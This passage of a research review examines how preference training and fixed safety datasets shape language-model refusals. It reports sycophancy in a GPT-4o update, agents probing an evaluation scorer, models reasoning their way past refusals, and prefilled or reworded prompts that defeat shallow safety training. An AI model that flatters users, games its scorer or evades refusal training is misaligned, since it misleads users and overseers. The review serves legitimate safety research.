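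Policies generalized well in this study too. A 34-billion-parameter policy trained to imitate only easy solutions scored 32.2%, compared with 35.4% for one trained to imitate solutions from every level. This was the largest such gap with imitation training. Even if the whole gap came from levels 4 and 5, which make up a little over half of the problems, it would be about 6 points there. The reward model probably helped mainly by letting the policy learn from hard questions without solutions, which a method that needs labelled answers cannot do.

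Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that language models often generalize well from easy to hard data without a reward model. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade level, and trained models on easy examples using several simple methods. These models sometimes did as well on hard examples as models trained on hard ones. They add that even developers who care only about hard tasks can do better by collecting easy data, because hard data costs more to label and its labels contain more mistakes.

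This supports the plan of labelling only what raters can judge, but it weakens the claim that reward models are special. If policies also carry over from easy tasks to hard ones, offline training on easy examples could achieve some of the same result. Sun and colleagues describe the tasks in this work as multiple-choice questions and regard MATH as a harder test. Answering multiple-choice questions is also partly a checking task, since the model only has to recognize the right option.

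Results on chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles that people find easy, with the correct first move as the label, and tested them on puzzles of every rating. Models trained only on puzzles rated 1,200 or below often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or above they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

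The labels were correct, so the failure came from difficulty alone. The experiment trained policies to choose moves rather than reward models to judge them, so it does not show that a reward model would have failed in the same way. But it shows that improvement can extend to somewhat harder tasks and still stop well before the hardest ones. A developer without answers to the hardest tasks would not see where it stopped.

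### Labels without raters

Another response to unreliable raters is to train without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents internal coherence maximization, which starts with unlabeled questions. A pretrained model labels them, and the algorithm removes contradictions, such as marking two different results for the same sum as correct. It then divides the examples into groups, trains the model on the labels of all groups but one, and has it relabel the remaining group. After several rounds, the model can predict each label from the others.

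*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method, debate and some others have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It explains that too many rules fit the labels alone, and that the pretrained model helps to choose among them because training favours the set of answers that, taken together, is most probable under that model. The paper adds that training as a whole is still partly supervised, because the pretrained model has learned from a large amount of human text.

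A model trained without rater labels cannot learn raters' mistakes from them. But the method finds answers that are coherent according to the pretrained model, and coherent answers can be false. For example, answers based on a widespread misconception can all agree with one another. Researchers can confirm that the coherent answers are correct on ordinary benchmarks, but coherence would be their only evidence on a question that nobody can answer.

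### Tasks that nobody can check

All these experiments need tasks with known answers so that researchers can measure success. Such tasks may be easier to learn from weak or easy labels than the tasks that matter most. Burns and colleagues call one form of this problem pretraining leakage. Their models' pretraining data probably included questions much like those in the benchmarks, so the weak labels may only have elicited knowledge that people had already explained in writing. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not come from human writing, and so might be harder to elicit.

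They reply with an experiment on image models. AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures to train two newer models that had already learned from images without labels or descriptions. The better of the two reached 64.2% accuracy with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, for a PGR of about 42%. The other was less accurate with correct labels and had a PGR of 58%. So the effect does not require a model to have seen the answers beforehand, at least for recognizing everyday objects.

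The same doubt applies to the mathematics results. People can solve level 5 problems, and Sun and colleagues withheld the solutions. They compare the hard levels to unsolved mathematical problems, but a competition problem was written to have an answer that known methods can reach. A reward model trained on easy problems already has most of what it needs to judge such an answer, but this may not be true in a new field of research. The chess result suggests that the distance between the tasks people label and the tasks they care about matters, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance when the harder tasks have no known answers.

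### Learning to predict the rater

The other objection is that a capable reward model may learn the raters' shortcut, like the students who relied on easy tests, rather than which answers are correct. Training favours the shortcut because it predicts the raters' choices better. Burns and colleagues call this failure the human simulator, a term from earlier work on the same problem. They note that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels would produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

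If the developer removes every case in which the raters are wrong, both models predict all the remaining choices, so the comparisons cannot show which model the developer has trained. The two differ only on harder tasks, for which there are no labels. If the bias towards simple rules that Swamy and colleagues describe holds, the outcome depends on whether "correct" or "what these raters would approve" is simpler for the model to represent, and neither is always simpler.

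Burns and colleagues' strong models agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. But larger models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

The loss that raised the PGR on language benchmarks works by weakening imitation further. For each example, the training target mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current prediction, which gets a weight of up to 75% in the largest models. At that weight, if the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student classifies it as right, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. The student's prediction can then override the supervisor's label, which helps only when the student's prediction is better. The method also requires a rough estimate of how many labels should be positive,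 which developers have for balanced benchmarks but seldom for open-ended work.

A model that imitates its weak supervisor may still hold better information than its answers show. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their strong models, using correct labels. Its average accuracy was 72% before the models were fine-tuned on weak labels and 78% afterward, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the models' internal activity. The classifier still needed some correct labels, so this method would help most when experts can judge a small sample of the hard tasks.

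The main weakness of these replies is that the supervisors were small language models. During pretraining, large models learn to predict what people write, mistakes included, but they do not learn to imitate small models. Human errors may therefore be much easier for them to copy than a small model's errors, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their results look better than they should. They suggest having children of about eight label data for today's strongest models, which would replace the small model's errors with human ones. Researchers would still need the right answers to score the result, so that experiment would not show what happens on tasks that nobody can check.

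## Safety training on fixed data, in experiments and released models

In theory, teaching a model to refuse known kinds of dangerous request comes closest to meeting the three conditions for relying on a fixed dataset: the labels are correct, the failures are foreseen and appear in the data, and the policy stays near the answers the data covers. Tang and colleagues also found a smaller online advantage on harmlessness than on summarization or helpfulness. Direct tests have had mixed results, which depended heavily on which pairs of answers the dataset contained.

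### DPO and PPO on the same safety data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO and PPO on SafeRLHF, a set of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each entry holds two answers to a question and records which is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe at all. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful answer as preferred when both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained to imitate the example answers in Alpaca, a general dataset. They evaluated the results with scoring models released with SafeRLHF, and did not use those models in training.

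| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after imitating the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO in four rounds on the policy's own answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |

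Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model from the developers of the SafeRLHF dataset. After training on the raw comparisons, almost half of the DPO model's answers were unsafe, compared with one in 200 for PPO. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the distance between the starting policy's answers and those in SafeRLHF. Bringing the policy closer to the data by first training it to imitate the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's safety rate by 16 percentage points.

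They also reproduced the problem on a toy task with eight prompts, eight possible answers and comparisons that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated some uncovered answers too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from giving them often.

Careful selection of pairs closed most of the gap. The remaining difference still matters for safety, because a 95.8% safety rate means about one answer in 24 is unsafe. The selection also lowered helpfulness below the starting policy's, because it removed pairs of two safe answers, from which the policy had been learning what makes a safe answer useful.

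In the last row of the table, the policy wrote new answers in each round and a learned reward model labelled them. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, so sampling new answers helped even without new human judgements. Xu and colleagues do not explain why helpfulness stayed well below PPO's. The scoring models come from the same project as the data and probably share its raters' mistakes, though raters are likely to make fewer mistakes judging plainly dangerous answers than judging programs.

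Later work has mostly looked for offline ways to balance helpfulness and safety. *Safe RLHF*, the method that came with the dataset, treats safety as a constraint and needs several rounds of online reinforcement learning. *BSO* (2026) describes substitutes built on DPO that need less compute. One of them, CDPO, scores each recorded answer as its helpfulness minus λ times its harm and relabels the pairs by the combined score. If a detailed answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and a refusal scores 0 for both, the detailed answer ranks higher when λ is 1 and the refusal ranks higher when λ is 3. Another method, SACPO, trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards. These methods change how much harm counts against an answer, but they still learn only from the answers in the dataset.

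### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Preference training can make a model less safe even when the labels are correct. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) tested Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both answers were refusals or neither was, the reward model PairRM chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8% on the training prompts, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

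Because the models were already fairly safe, more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO was therefore mostly training each model to prefer one refusal over another, which can lower the probability of both.

Razin and colleagues explain why with answers of a single token. A language model chooses a token by comparing its internal state, a list of numbers, with a stored vector for each token. They prove that during training the log-probability of any other token z changes at a rate set by

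$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every such token. Here W_z is the vector for z, W₊ and W₋ are the vectors for the preferred and rejected tokens, and the brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The tokens that gain most are those that resemble the difference between the two answers, which may look nothing like the preferred answer.

Suppose each vector is a single number that measures disagreement: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards less disagreement. A step of size one changes the probabilities as follows:

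| | Never | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After training | 8% | 41% | 51% |

DPO's loss has fallen because "No" was twice as likely as "Never" and is now more than five times as likely. But "No" has itself become less likely, and the model now usually answers "Yes". Something similar happened when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on one prompt at a time. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

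For longer answers they measure similarity with a score called CHES. Let H₊ and H₋ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_{+}, H_{-} \rangle - \lVert H_{+} \rVert^2$$

and a higher score means a more similar pair. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, and DPO then raised refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding an imitation term to the loss prevented the drop too, with a smaller gain in refusals. DPO on answers from a wide mix of models, which people had labelled, also caused no drop.

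Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers both tended to score high, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. Xu and colleagues discarded these same kinds of pairs. In both studies, the useful pairs contained one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

The starting model had written every answer in Razin and colleagues' data, so a mismatch between the policy and the dataset did not cause the failure. Most pairs lacked a harmful answer that the judge had marked as worse. An online run with a sound reward model would have sampled the new harmful answers and scored them low, although they did not test this. Their models were small, and they note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where the answers that gain probability may be as good as the preferred ones.

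### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A model can pass ordinary safety tests when training has changed little more than how it begins its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. The chat version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests in their benchmark. The version without safety training complied with 68.6% of those requests, but with only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even without safety training, the model had learned that text beginning this way is likely to continue as a refusal.

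Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing the first token of an answer and a 90% chance of completing the answer after that token, it gives the answer less than once in a thousand times unless something else supplies the first token. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between models with and without safety training at each position in harmful answers and found most of it in the first few tokens. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

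Online training does not remove the shortcut by itself. The reward model scores answers that the policy writes, and a policy that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening. Training therefore has almost nothing to correct, even though a user can push the policy into a harmful answer. Human-written example answers leave the same gap, because it would be unnatural to begin a dangerous answer and then refuse halfway through.

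Qi and colleagues closed much of the gap with 256 fixed examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. In half of the training steps on average, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep its other behavior unchanged. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also became more resistant, though less completely, to attacks it had not been trained on. An attack that adds a computed string of text to the request still succeeded on 18.4% of their benchmark, down from 36.5%.

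Two years of further work suggest that depth depends more on the training examples and their order than on whether training is online. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, DPO in stages lowered the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much as standard DPO, with an average effect of 9.0 rather than 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer goes on. The model apparently still represents the harm in what it is writing, even where training has not taught it to stop.

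Reinforcement learning can use similar examples. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) trains models that write out their thinking before they answer. It starts the model off with unsafe reasoning on harmful requests and needless refusals on harmless ones, so the model earns a high reward only by changing course. It reports better safety and fewer needless refusals, with mathematical ability intact. A person still had to foresee these failures and put them into the training prompts.

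### What developers' recipes show

Few developers rely on one method. Razin and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 as a successful use of direct preference training, but for instruction following and benchmark performance, not safety. Tülu 3, an open recipe from Lambert and colleagues (2024), mixes safety examples into a much broader set of training data. Like Tülu 3, the open OLMo models train first by imitating example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports gains from the final stage, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains from every stage of its reasoning model.

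The safety portion of these datasets can be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the OLMo 3 recipe without the reinforcement learning, with 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the answers (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, combines imitation with reinforcement learning to train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI was still using both steps in 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its models learn first from ideal answers and then from reinforcement learning with many reward signals, including safety.

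The separate training stages are easiest to see in OLMo 3, because its developers released the model after each one. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests, using a language model to judge whether each final answer gave substantial help.

| Unsafe answers | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
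|---|---|---|
| Before any tuning | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Ordinary assistant, after imitation | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary assistant, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning model, after imitation | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning model, after DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

On SORRY-Bench, training the ordinary assistant to imitate a fixed set of answers removed 36 of the 39 points. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but it stayed above the ordinary assistant's level after imitation. The increase under DPO resembles what Razin and colleagues found, but nobody has checked whether probability moved away from refusals in the same way.

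Latif and colleagues warn against reading these figures as effects of the methods. The stages differed in data and goals, and the reasoning and ordinary versions also differ in their data. DPO may have raised the unsafe rate because its pairs were mostly about other things, such as following instructions precisely, rather than because DPO is bad for safety. A developer's own reports of gains at each stage also don't separate the effect of a method from the effect of the new data that came with it. To separate them, a developer would have to use the same safety data in an offline and an online stage, both starting from the same model, as Xu and colleagues did with far fewer resources.

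There is another reason why a recipe's use of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that refusals need it. In the OLMo models, reinforcement learning improves skills that a program can check. Low rates of compliance with harmful requests on benchmarks are also measured on requests in their usual wording. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style.

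### Safety training that later training undoes

Even when training on a fixed safety dataset makes a model safe, the next stage of training can make it unsafe. The theory of coverage leaves this out because it describes the policy immediately after training on the safety data. A fourth condition for relying on fixed data is therefore that later training, including online training for capability, must not undo the safety training.

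Training on harmless data can be enough to break this condition. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to 3.3%. Gemma's rate barely changed after training on any of these tasks. When Qi and colleagues trained on harmful examples, the model's predictions changed most for the first tokens of an answer, which fits their view that refusals depend on the first few words. They then limited how much training could change the predictions for the first five tokens. With this limit, the rate of harmful answers after the summarization training was 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

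Those tests used imitation. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies models trained to reason about mathematics or code, by imitation or reinforcement learning, and finds that they could use their written reasoning to justify not refusing. Latif and colleagues found that unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests rose from 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B to 15.4% for VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on it. Without further training, switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models also raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase might be chance. A safety result measured in one mode therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other.

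OLMo 3's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell during reinforcement learning, so later online training need not make a model less safe. The developers also released versions that went straight from the untuned model to reinforcement learning. Their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% for a version trained on following instructions to 55.7% for one with general training, compared with 39.0% for the untuned model, so the training goal made more difference than the use of reinforcement learning.

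*Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a repair using as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning in the training data gives refusal rates above 95% on safety benchmarks with no loss of reasoning ability. This suggests that developers could meet the fourth condition with fixed data by adding a short round of safety training after each round of capability training and then testing again. This approach is only as reliable as the tests, and the 91.5% figure for reworded requests shows how much ordinary tests can miss.

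Researchers disagree about whether online training repairs models' safety better than training on fixed data does. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than imitating STAR-1, a set of 1,000 selected safety examples, did. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 49.2% to 47.5% with STAR-1 and was 49.7% with reinforcement learning.

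*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that GRPO, the online method, can lose its learning signal on the requests where a model is least safe. GRPO learns only from differences between the answers in a group. If the model refuses such a request 2% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no refusal 85% of the time, and there may be no difference to learn from. The paper adds that stronger safety training tends to make the model refuse harmless requests too.

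Latif and colleagues encountered the weakness when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer. They added a safety instruction to the prompts during training to get more safe answers, then removed it for testing. After GRPO with 1,000 prompts, 15.2% of responses were still unsafe, and accuracy on a mathematics test had fallen from 93.0% to 88.0%.

Evolution strategies did better with only 30 prompts. The method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores the answers of each and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. With an added pull towards the original weights, it cut unsafe responses to 9.9% and kept the mathematics score at 92.5%. Both methods are online. The comparison shows that a repair is possible, but it doesn't establish which method is best, because each was run only once, with different prompts and budgets, and the model that judged the final test had also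 supplied the rewards.

### When the online reward is wrong

Training on an online reward can also teach a model the wrong behaviour before reviewers notice it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and later wrote that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

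OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 points higher. With one new signal added, the honest answer still scores 0.18 higher overall, and with two, 0.06 higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher, and reinforcement learning then increases flattery for as long as training continues. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

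The checks before release missed some of the same flaws that the reward missed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update based on the user data. Like the raters in Wen and colleagues' study, the users approved of answers that a better judge would have marked down.

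Most of the remedies concern review rather than the reward. OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and invite some users to an early trial. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Neither account reports a controlled test of which change caused the sycophancy.

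Offline training might not have avoided the problem. If OpenAI had turned the same clicks into pairs of preferred and rejected answers and trained with DPO, the policy would still have learned to agree with users. The equivalence results suggest that, with enough data and exact training, it would have learned this as thoroughly as it did online. In practice, though, a developer could have read a sample of the pairs before training, and the policy would have stopped changing once training on the fixed dataset ended.

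More capable systems can investigate the scorer as well as exploit a reward's mistakes. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This was an evaluation, and METR did not examine earlier incidents in training, so its report does not show that a particular reward taught the behaviour. The report does make it less safe to assume that a scorer's mistakes will stay hidden from the policy being scored.

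### What fixed data prevents and what it misses

The main arguments for training safety on fixed data are that the policy cannot search for mistakes in the reward and that people can inspect every answer before the policy learns from it. This protection is partial, because a policy can still learn a shortcut from data that people have checked. One such shortcut is to change only the opening words of an answer, which Qi and colleagues describe as a kind of reward hacking. Models learn it from example answers as well as from reinforcement learning.

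The argument against training on fixed data is that nothing corrects the failures it creates. DPO's loss kept falling as Razin and colleagues' models stopped refusing, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought training was going well. Sampling a few hundred answers to dangerous requests would have exposed the problem. This takes few resources compared with online training, and a developer can pair the failures with refusals and add them to the next dataset. Xu and colleagues did something similar with repeated rounds of DPO and reached a 99.7% safety rate.

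This compromise depends on someone recognizing the failure. A person or a language model can usually tell a refusal from dangerous instructions, so a developer can rely on fixed data for known kinds of request if they keep sampling the model in every mode and after every later stage of training. Sycophancy was harder to catch because users had rated the answers favourably, and the testers who sensed a problem could not point to a measurement that showed it.
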